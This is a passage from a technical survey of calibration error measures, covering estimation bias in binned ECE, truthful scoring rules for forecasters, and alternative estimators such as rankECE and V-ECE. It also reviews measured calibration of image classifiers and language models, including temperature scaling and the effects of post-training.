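| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Interval calibration error | 0 | 0.02 |
| Kernel calibration error | 0 | 0.049 |

Smooth calibration error (smCE) is also practical to measure. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) describes how to compute it by solving a standard linear optimisation problem with one weight for each test case. The estimate from N test cases typically has an error of order 1/√N. Smooth calibration error also bounds the post-processing gap, which is the amount by which the best gentle adjustment of the forecasts would reduce the squared error. This gap lies between smCE² and 2 × smCE. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization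 Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) uses these bounds to study training.

### Estimating ECE takes assumptions

No such guarantee exists for ECE. Suppose a predictor never gives the same probability twice and all its predictions are close to 0.5. In one population, every outcome is a fair coin toss, so ECE is almost 0. In another, the exact prediction determines the outcome, so ECE is almost 0.5. For example, a prediction of 0.50013 might always mean rain and 0.50014 never, with rain and no-rain values so finely mixed that half of any narrow range means rain. A sample without repeated predictions looks like a random scatter of ones and zeros in both populations.

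Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a precise version for the squared form of ECE, which averages the squared gap. If the predictor's outputs cover some range around a value c, then for any estimator there is a population in which its average answer is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 this is 0.125, half the difference between the values of roughly 0 and 0.25 in the two populations above. More data doesn't reduce the bound. For any fixed population, a good estimator approaches the right answer as the sample grows, but nobody can say in advance how large a sample it needs.

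A limit on the calibration curve's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls, helps to estimate calibration error from finite data. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* that continuity alone isn't enough, because a continuous curve can still oscillate arbitrarily fast. The monotone assumption behind the pool-adjacent-violators method is sufficient, because a curve that never falls can't rise by more than 1 in total.

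Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, rankECE, sorts the cases by prediction, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus prediction) by the next one's, and averages the products. Neighbouring predictions are nearly equal, so the two outcomes behave like independent draws at the same prediction. Chance errors therefore cancel on average, while a systematic gap remains. If the calibration curve never falls, rankECE is on average within 3/N of the squared ECE. Random error is a bigger problem. For 1,000 cases, their general guarantee at 95% confidence is only about ±0.10, whereas a constant gap of 0.1 gives a squared ECE of 0.01.

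No finite sample can confirm that a curve has limited variation. Ciosek and colleagues get around this by adding a little random noise to the classifier's outputs. The noise makes the curve smooth, whatever its original shape, and it hardly affected performance in their experiments. The resulting bound applies to the noisy classifier, not to the original.

### Forecasters who gain by misreporting

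Even a measure that is easy to estimate can be a bad one for forecasters to optimize. A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by reporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in which such a forecaster can get a lower expected error by reporting something else.

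Suppose weather comes in three-day blocks. The first day has a 50% chance of rain, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 days, it will rain on roughly half of the 100 first days but seldom on exactly half, so the forecaster's average ECE is about 0.013. A dishonest forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If it rains that day, the forecaster says 50% again on the second day, which is dry. If it doesn't, the forecaster says 50% again on the third day, which is wet. Exactly half of the days marked 50% are then wet, so the dishonest forecaster's ECE is 0, even though the forecaster conceals a certain outcome in every block.

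Smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration also reward a forecaster for misreporting on later days to cancel earlier errors. Squared error doesn't, because it is strictly proper, but it measures more than calibration. Haghtalab and colleagues pick days by coin toss, compute the smooth calibration error on those days only, and average over all possible selections. The forecaster can no longer rely on a later day to cancel an earlier error, because a selection may include one and leave out the other. They prove that honest reports then come within a constant factor of the lowest achievable error.

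Honest forecasts can also score worse than dishonest ones when the forecaster makes all the forecasts at once. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider true probabilities that are all different and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. For 1,000 patients with such risks, honest forecasts have an ECE of about 0.48 on the sample, because each forecast is compared with a single outcome. Forecasting 0.5 for every patient lowers it to about 0.013. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for smooth calibration error and the other standard measures, replacing all forecasts with their average never increases the measured error.

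Their alternative, the averaged two-bin calibration error, is exactly truthful in this setting. It splits the forecasts at a boundary b, adds up forecast minus outcome on each side, squares the two sums, adds the squares and divides by N². The final value is the average over all b between 0 and 1:

average over b of (1/N²) × [ (Σ_{z<b} (z − y))² + (Σ_{z≥b} (z − y))² ].

Its expected value has two parts. One comes from the difference between the forecasts and the true probabilities, and is zero for honest forecasts. The other comes from chance variation in the outcomes, and the forecasts cannot change it, because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the boundary divides them. Ordinary squared binned ECE lacks this property because it divides each squared sum by the number of cases in the bin, so a forecaster can gain by moving cases between bins.

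The result doesn't automatically extend to classifiers with more than two classes. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a truthful two-outcome measure does not stay truthful when it is applied to the model's reported confidence.

It also does not extend to forecasts made day by day. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that no exactly truthful measure can also separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in the long run. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether it rains on each of ten days, and rain is certain on the next ten. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. If they are, an honest forecaster will have said 50% on ten dry days and will look badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% through the rain will look perfectly calibrated, because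 it rained on half of the 20 days. A measure that ignores the order of the days and favours records that look calibrated will therefore give the dishonest forecaster a better score. The full proof also covers measures that account for order. The practical harm is slight, because forecasters gain from lying only in rare circumstances. The paper also constructs measures for which the possible gain shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts.

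### Losses of people who act on the forecasts

A forecaster can be very close to calibrated and still mislead people who act on its forecasts. If we reverse the earlier example, so that the forecaster says 0.51 before dry days and 0.49 before wet ones, the distance from calibration is still only 0.01. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain exceeds 50% will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one.

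Calibration decision loss measures this harm. For a given decision, it compares what people get by taking the forecasts at face value with what they could have got by consistently swapping some actions for others, such as leaving the umbrella at home whenever the forecast would have led them to carry it. Gopalan and Hu define the loss as the worst case over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero exactly when the forecaster is calibrated. In the reversed example, with a payoff of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, the loss is 1, its maximum.

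The decision loss is never more than twice the ECE, which gives plain ECE an advantage over the smoother measures. But the decision loss is as hard to estimate as ECE. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts never repeat and all lie between 1/3 and 2/3. The true loss is 0, but the loss measured on a sample of any size is at least 1/9, because with hindsight people could have chosen a separate action for each forecast.

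Bairaktari and colleagues propose that people round each forecast before acting on it, in which case they lose at most twice the binned ECE. With N forecasts and about N^(1/3) bins (ten bins for 1,000 forecasts), a calibrated forecaster's expected binned ECE shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3). Their new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, shrinks at nearly the fastest possible rate and is also continuous. The protection applies only to people who round the forecasts in the prescribed way, but users can choose to do that, while they can't control the shape of a predictor's errors.

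Protecting users conflicts with truthfulness when forecasts come one at a time. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) prove that if a measure bounds every user's loss and stays small for someone who forecasts 50% for fair coin tosses, a forecaster can sometimes score much better by misreporting. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise. For that case they propose step calibration error, which totals the errors of all forecasts at or below a cut-off, takes the largest such total over all cut-offs, and again averages over random selections of days.

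### The case for keeping plain ECE

In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) defend the usual practice. When there are finitely many kinds of case, ECE can jump only at predictors that give exactly the same probability to at least two of them, which a predictor chosen at random would almost never do. They also suggest that noise in data and training keeps real models away from such predictors. However, they show that with a continuous range of cases, ECE can jump even at a predictor that gives each probability to only a negligible share of cases.

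Their experiments are more persuasive than the noise argument. They built a continuous version of ECE by adding noise to a model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities, and compared it with binned ECE on the standard image benchmarks CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two measures gave nearly identical results across a range of models. Binned ECE is also easy to read off a reliability diagram, whereas no similar diagram shows a smooth calibration error of 0.0049.

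However, Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated. The image experiments don't rule out such reversals for closely matched models, and agreement between two smoothed quantities doesn't show that either is close to the exact ECE. Binned ECE is probably good enough for comparing models on the same test set if the ranking holds for several numbers of bins. It is a poor basis for paying forecasters or choosing which model to release, because it can reward misreporting.

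## Simulations in which the true calibration error is known

On real data, nobody can check an estimate of calibration error against the true value, because the true calibration curve is unknown. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true curve, draws many sets of outcomes from it, and estimates the error from each set without using the curve. The average estimate minus the true value is the estimator's bias.

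Binned ECE has two opposite biases. Grouping predictions into bins hides some of the true error, which makes the estimate too low. Chance variation in the outcomes counts as error, which makes the estimate too high. Which effect is larger depends on the number of cases, the number of bins and how well calibrated the predictor is.

### Error hidden within bins

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binned ECE is never above the true ECE, because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. Splitting the bins further can only raise binned ECE or leave it unchanged.

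In the worst case, binning hides nearly all the error, as it did when eleven bins put the forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 together. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any set of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

They also looked for hidden error in a real image classifier, VGG16, which was right on 64.3% of ImageNet pictures. They first corrected its confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores, and then measured the root-mean-square calibration error on 25,000 other pictures. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. If these figures aren't corrected for chance, noise explains part of the rise. With 25,000 pictures and 100 bins, noise can increase the squared error by as much as 0.001, and going from 0.02 to 0.04 increases it by only 0.0012.

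### Error added by chance

Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor makes 1,500 predictions, all very close to 0.5, and an analyst sorts them into 15 bins of 100. The event should happen about 50 times in each bin, but the observed frequency will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, so the expected gap between the observed frequency and the prediction is about 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 in each bin. The binned ECE is the average of these gaps, so its expected value is also about 0.04, although the true ECE is 0.

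Using more bins makes this worse, because each bin has fewer cases.

| Bins | Cases per bin | Expected binned ECE | True ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 60 | 25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 150 | 10 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

For a calibrated predictor with B equal-sized bins and N cases in total, the estimated calibration error exceeds the true value of zero by about 0.8 × √(z(1 − z) × B/N) on average, where z is the typical prediction. Outcomes vary less when predictions are near 0.95 than when they are near 0.5, so with 15 bins of 100 cases each, the excess at 0.95 would be only about 0.017.

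The excess shrinks quickly when the predictor is miscalibrated. If the event in this example happened 55% of the time instead of 50%, the true ECE would be 0.05 and the expected binned ECE about 0.058, so chance would add only 0.008. The excess shrinks because upward and downward deviations mostly cancel when the true gap is large, whereas a deviation in either direction counts as error when the true gap is zero.

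### Simulations modelled on image classifiers

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured these biases under more realistic conditions. They used the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each classifier, they fitted a smooth distribution to its top-label confidence and a simple calibration curve to its record of right and wrong answers. They then treated the fitted curve as the truth and drew 1,000 simulated datasets from it at each sample size. They used root-mean-square error throughout.

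The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, as in the calculation by hand. Even with 5,000 cases, the usual estimate for such a model could be too high by 2 percentage points. With 200 cases, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the model's confidence was distributed, so subtracting the same amount from every published figure would not correct the bias.

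In the simulations, equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of cases, also gave less bias than the more common equal-width bins on all three datasets. The CIFAR models are highly confident in most of their answers, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin, where errors can cancel, and leave only a few in the lower bins, where the frequencies are very noisy. The advantage of equal-mass bins was smaller on ImageNet, where confidence was more spread out.

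Roelofs and colleagues also asked how much data it takes to detect miscalibration, allowing one false alarm in 20. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

### How many bins to use

The best number of bins balances hidden error against added error. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove a bound on the two together, provided that the calibration curve has no jumps and its slope never exceeds some limit s. For equal-width bins, the average difference between binned ECE and true ECE is at most

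(1 + s)/B + √(2 ln 2 × B/N).

Adding bins reduces the first term, which covers the error hidden by grouping, but increases the second, which covers chance variation. The total is smallest when B grows in proportion to N^(1/3), and the bound then shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3). With eight times as much data, the best number of bins therefore doubles and the bound halves.

With s = 1 and 10,000 cases, the formula gives about 49 bins and a maximum average difference of 0.12. That bound is far too loose to serve as a margin of error for a model whose ECE is 0.02. The growth rate is more useful than the constants, and it is consistent with Roelofs and colleagues' finding that the best number of bins rises with sample size. The theory doesn't explain the advantage of equal-mass bins, since the bound for those bins has the same growth rate but larger constants.

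### Subtracting the expected noise

Meteorologists had already proposed a correction for the squared error, and Kumar and colleagues worked out how much data it saves. With f for the observed frequency in a bin, z for the average prediction and n for the number of cases, the debiased estimate is

Σ (n/N) × [ (f − z)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1) ].

The subtracted term estimates how far the frequency would vary by chance. In the example with 15 bins of 100, the uncorrected squared error averages 0.0025 and the corrected one averages 0. To estimate a given squared error to within half its value, the uncorrected method needs a sample roughly proportional to the number of bins, while the corrected method needs one roughly proportional to the square root of the number of bins. With 100 times as many bins, the corrected method needs about 10 times as much data and the uncorrected method about 100 times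 as much.

These guarantees apply to predictors with a limited number of output values, each reasonably common. For other predictors, the correction removes the added noise but can't recover error hidden within bins. Kumar and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 also misses this hidden error, because it compares estimates with a binned error. They treated 7,000 images as the whole population, drew smaller samples from them, and compared each estimate with the binned error on all 7,000. The debiased estimate was much closer with 100 bins, but the results were mixed with 10.

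Ordinary ECE has no equally simple correction because it uses absolute values. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new frequencies around the observed ones, finding how much this raises the ECE on average, and subtracting that amount. They do not prove that this works, but it did well in their image experiments. In the 15-bin example, it would lower the average estimate only from 0.04 to about 0.023, because the observed frequencies it simulates around are already off the diagonal by chance.

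The sweep method of Roelofs and colleagues instead chooses the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until the observed frequency falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins without such a fall. The method assumes that the true curve never falls. In the simulations modelled on real classifiers, its average absolute bias was about 31% lower than that of the debiased estimator. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, so the choice between them depends partly on how miscalibrated the analyst expects the model to be.

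### V-ECE: scoring a correction on held-out data

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins by turning the estimate into a prediction task. The method has three steps:

1. Split the test cases into five parts and use four of them to fit a recalibration function g, which turns each prediction z into an estimate of the true frequency.
2. For each case in the fifth part, use g only to decide whether the prediction is too low or too high. If it is too low, score the case as outcome minus prediction. If it is too high, score it as prediction minus outcome.
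3. Repeat so that each part is held out once, and average all the scores.

In symbols, with y for the outcome,

V-ECE = (1/N) × Σ sign(g(zᵢ) − zᵢ) × (yᵢ − zᵢ).

Suppose g indicates that forecasts of 0.8 are too high, and it rains on 21 of 30 held-out days with that forecast. The wet days score −0.2 each and the dry days 0.8, so the average is (−4.2 + 7.2)/30 = 0.10, which is the gap between 0.80 and 0.70. If g had indicated that they were too low, the average would be −0.10. Mistakes in g can therefore only lower the expected score, so V-ECE is on average no higher than the true ECE. This requires independent cases but no assumption about the shape of the curve.

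The method also works with an inaccurate g, as long as g is on the correct side of the prediction. g will most often be on the wrong side where the gap is small, and there the mistake has little effect on the estimate. The squared version requires the size of the gap and is much harder to estimate. In the tests by Berta and colleagues, V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the ordinary ECE of two-class models but less than half of the squared error.

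No estimator of ordinary ECE can be exactly right on average. Suppose a predictor always gives a probability of 50% and the event's true frequency is t. The average of any estimate based on N outcomes is then a polynomial in t. But the true ECE, |t − 1/2|, has a corner at t = 1/2, so no polynomial can equal it for every t. V-ECE is biased downward and can be negative. When the estimate is negative, Berta and colleagues report zero. This brings the individual estimate closer to the true ECE, but the average can then slightly exceed the true ECE when a model is almost calibrated.

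V-ECE was tested on the real predictions of 344 classifiers of tabular data, such as records of bank customers, paired with simulated outcomes. For each classifier, a flexible model was fitted to a separate set of predictions and outcomes. The fitted curve was treated as the truth, and new outcomes were drawn from it. The median true ECE of the two-class models was only 0.012.

For these models, binned ECE with 15 bins was too high in more than two-thirds of the simulated datasets, and V-ECE was too high in at most about a third. V-ECE was clearly more accurate than equal-width binning but only slightly more accurate than equal-mass binning. For the squared error, the debiased estimator was nearly as accurate as V-ECE. V-ECE's advantage was much larger with more than two classes, where binning whole lists of probabilities is impractical. The only established estimator in that comparison,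 which averages over similar predictions, was too high almost every time.

Several simpler estimators, which fit and score on the same data, were better than V-ECE at ranking two-class models by ordinary ECE. They overestimate the error, but a bias that all the models share doesn't change how the models rank.

### rankECE: comparing neighbouring predictions

Chatterjee and Barber's estimator multiplies the errors of neighbouring predictions to estimate the squared ECE. For any curve, its average lies between zero and the true value. The average is far below the true value only if the curve rises and falls many times relative to the number of cases. The basic version assumes that no two predictions are identical, but they extend it to allow ties.

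RankECE's main advantage over binning is with irregular curves. In one example, predictions are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, and the gap switches between +0.2 and −0.2 through 25 full cycles. The true squared ECE is 0.04. With 10,000 cases, rankECE averages at least 0.038. Apart from noise, binning with ten bins can detect at most 0.016 of the 0.04, wherever the bin boundaries lie.

Chatterjee and Barber also simulated several fixed curves, including a smooth quadratic, one with ten alternating spikes, and one that oscillates faster and faster. They compared rankECE with four rules for the number of bins.

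| Number of bins | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | Missed much of the error when the curve oscillated |
| N/20 | Stayed too high even in large samples |
| √N or N^(1/3) | Approached the truth, but needed much more data for irregular curves |

The average of rankECE over 100 repetitions was closer to the true calibration error across all the curves, but a single estimate can be much further off. For the calibrated predictor with 1,500 cases, rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.0065, compared with 0.0009 for the debiased estimate with 15 bins. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, rankECE would detect a constant gap of 0.10 only about half the time, whereas the debiased estimate would detect a gap of 0.04 about as often. Averaging within bins helps when the gap changes slowly, because it removes noise and hides little of the gap.

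Berta and colleagues did not include rankECE in their comparison, and the two methods target different quantities, so there is no direct evidence about which is better.

### What to report

A binned ECE is hard to interpret unless the number of test cases, the number of bins and the binning method are reported. Equal-mass bins are the better default.

It also helps to report the binned ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would have scored. The analyst can find this by recomputing the ECE in each of the simulations used for consistency bars. In the 15-bin example this gives about 0.04, so a measured value of 0.045 would be no evidence of miscalibration. Subtracting 0.04 from the measured value would overcorrect when the true error is larger, because chance then adds less.

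V-ECE is a good second estimate of ordinary ECE, especially with more than two classes, as long as readers know that it tends to be too low. For squared error with two classes, the debiased estimate is simple and accurate if the curve is smooth. rankECE is worth adding when the sample is large and the curve may be irregular.

### Whether real models resemble the simulated curves

These recommendations depend on the curves researchers chose to simulate. Roelofs and colleagues considered only curves that never fall, which favours their own sweep method. They also compared the binned error of each real classifier with the average from its simulated version. The simulated error was higher for all six CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and lower for all four CIFAR-100 models, with differences of 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points. Some differences are larger than the 2-point bias they found for a calibrated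 model with 5,000 cases, although they regard the match as close.

Berta and colleagues allowed more complicated curves, but their fitted curves contain estimation noise and may be rougher than the true curves. Most of their two-class models were well calibrated, so the results are weaker evidence about models with large calibration errors.

Changing the simulated calibration curve can reverse the ranking of estimators. One estimator, which smooths over nearby predictions, did well in its developers' simulation. Among the seven estimators that Roelofs and colleagues compared, it had by far the largest bias on curves fitted to image classifiers, but the smallest when they made the same models perfectly calibrated. None of these simulations used curves fitted to the answers of large language models.

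## Measured calibration of image classifiers and language models

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that newer networks no longer did. It compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with ResNet, a newer design with 110 layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

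"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" measured top-label ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, for networks trained on six image and four text datasets. Most results were between 4% and 10%.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that a correction with a single adjustable number removed most of this error. A classifier computes a score for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number T, the temperature, before that last step:

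P(class k) = exp(sₖ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sₖ is the score of class k and the sum runs over all classes. If three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 87% when T = 1 and 67% when T = 2. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples kept out of training.

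| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Bird species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Newsgroup posts | Word-averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters news | Word-averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

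The large ResNet's corrected error of 1.26% is close to the roughly 1% that a perfectly calibrated network would show by chance with 15 bins and 10,000 test images. Temperature scaling didn't help on the Reuters articles, but there was little error to remove.

More flexible corrections did no better. One fits a separate factor for each class, and the factors came out nearly equal on these networks, which suggests that the networks were overconfident to a similar degree across classes. Another mixes the scores of all the classes. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues had to fit its 10,100 numbers on only 5,000 images, and it raised the large ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%.

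### Why the networks were overconfident

ECE rose when Guo and colleagues made a network deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training), or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They didn't claim to have established causes, but their training curves suggest an explanation.

Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss only by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of the right class from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that image from 0.11 to 0.01. But if the network instead raises the probability of the wrong class from 0.90 to 0.99 on a new two-class image, the probability of the right class falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. In one CIFAR-100 run, the loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so someone who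 cared only about accuracy would have kept training.

### Later image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Two of the newest families, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, although the 2017 results had seemed to imply that calibration would keep getting worse as networks improved. Neither family uses convolution, the sliding-filter operation that is the main operation in ResNet and LeNet. Both families kept their advantage after temperature scaling, so it was not only a result of being less overconfident on average.

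The older finding about size partly held. Within most families, larger models had a somewhat higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet pictures, though they were also more accurate. On blurred or otherwise altered pictures, larger models were better calibrated.

The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference to calibration. After temperature scaling, one ResNet-based model had an ECE of 1.85% when pretrained on 1.3 million images, 1.82% on 12.8 million and 1.85% on 300 million. (These figures come from 100 equal-mass bins of about 400 images each, for which a perfectly calibrated model would score around 1%.) Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture explains much of the remaining difference between model families. The evidence is only suggestive, because they reached this view partly by ruling out size and pretraining, and the families also differ in other details of training.

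### Multiple-choice questions

Language models start out better calibrated than image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when developers stop training. Language model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas image classifier developers often keep training to improve accuracy.

The early evidence came from multiple-choice tests. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and measured their calibration from the probability each model gave to each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection, they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

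Replacing one answer option with "none of the above" significantly reduced the models' accuracy and calibration. The researchers also had the models propose answers to open questions and then give the probability that each answer was true. These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included examples, but less so without them. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions worked well on the kind of question used in training but were poorly calibrated on other kinds.

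The best-known measurements are two plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023. They use a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Each plot groups the options into bins by the probability the model gave them (horizontal axis, "P(answer)") and shows the share of each bin that was correct (vertical axis, "P(correct)"). The base model's plot follows the diagonal closely, with a printed ECE of 0.007. After reinforcement learning, the model's ECE is 0.074.

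Both plots include every answer option, which can make the average error look smaller than it would for the top option alone. Suppose a model always assigns 90% probability to its top option and splits the other 10% evenly among the remaining three, but the top option is right only 80% of the time. The gap is 10 percentage points for the top option and 3.3 for each of the others, so the average over all four is 5 points, half the top-label ECE. Kadavath and colleagues also plotted every option, but computed ECE from the most likely option alone. If OpenAI averaged over everything it plotted, the two groups' numbers aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's caption doesn't give the formula or the number of questions or bins. The plots are also only indirect evidence about the δ in the theorems, which concerns generated text.

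Measured calibration depends on both the model and the question set. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, so its probabilities were about 3 percentage points too high. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, a gap of about 40 points.

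### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each open question and measured the model's confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer, however worded. The model is calibrated over meanings if this confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

More than 650 such tests covered open models from four families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two collections of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The error measure was a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into bins.

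Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a single sentence. Model size made no clear difference, unlike in the multiple-choice results, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration was also good on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that its developers chose because they were hard for GPT-4o, so difficult questions don't by themselves make a model overconfident.

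The sampling method slightly overestimates low confidence. A model that gives every birthday a probability of 1/365 will usually repeat at least one date in 50 replies, so its measured confidence will be 4% or more even though its true confidence is 0.3%.

Pretraining only rewards models for predicting the next token, so it may seem surprising that calibration extends to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it in terms of improvements that training is unlikely to miss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on many questions but right on only 60% of them. If it reduced the probability of all wordings of its favourite answer until they added up to 60%, its average loss on those questions would fall by

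0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

A model is provably perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The rest of the explanation is less certain because it assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, and that this adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing anything, how its replies will be distributed.

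The researchers tested the second condition by training small add-ons for Qwen models to predict the distribution of each model's answers to school mathematics problems. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, breaks this condition because the model usually can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the other 20 reach different wrong answers, the confidence is 60%. But across many such problems, the most common answer is right almost every time, so 60% is a fair estimate of how often a single reply is right but too low for the most common answer.

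The explanation also applies only to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that test, but their prompts included lettered answer options.

### The effect of post-training

The same tests gave worse results for models that had been through post-training. Many were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. For a closer look, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B:

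- the base model
- a version after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining
- a version with a further stage of direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each pair

The last version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since only the last stage stopped using the cross-entropy loss. However, that stage also used different data, and the comparison covers a single line of models. The GPT-4 plots are even less specific, because they compare a base model with a model that has been through all of post-training. None of these measurements shows which change in training caused the miscalibration.

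There is reason to expect rewards for right answers to cause overconfidence. Suppose a model's evidence makes answer A 60% likely and answer B 40% likely. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, it is calibrated and will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time. Training that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one therefore favours always answering A. The model's confidence over meanings is then 100%, although it is right only 60% of the time. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, also attribute worse calibration to such all-or-nothing rewards.

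They also describe a Llama chat model that, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, put over 60% of its probability on 5, when each number should have had 10%. No single reply is wrong, so an ECE based on correctness can't detect this error. Other work they review found that each stage of post-training further reduced the variety of a model's output.

Some miscalibration is easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. After a correction fitted to labelled answers, GPT-4o's ECE, measured with ten equal-mass bins, was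 at most 4.8% on every benchmark. This kind of correction assigns the same confidence to all answers that had the same raw confidence, so nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's MMLU answers would still have had identical confidence.

### Confidence stated in words

Users of a chatbot rarely see its token probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. Jason Wei and colleagues, who introduced SimpleQA in 2024, asked models to state their confidence. According to Hu and colleagues, stated confidence was higher than accuracy for every model tested.

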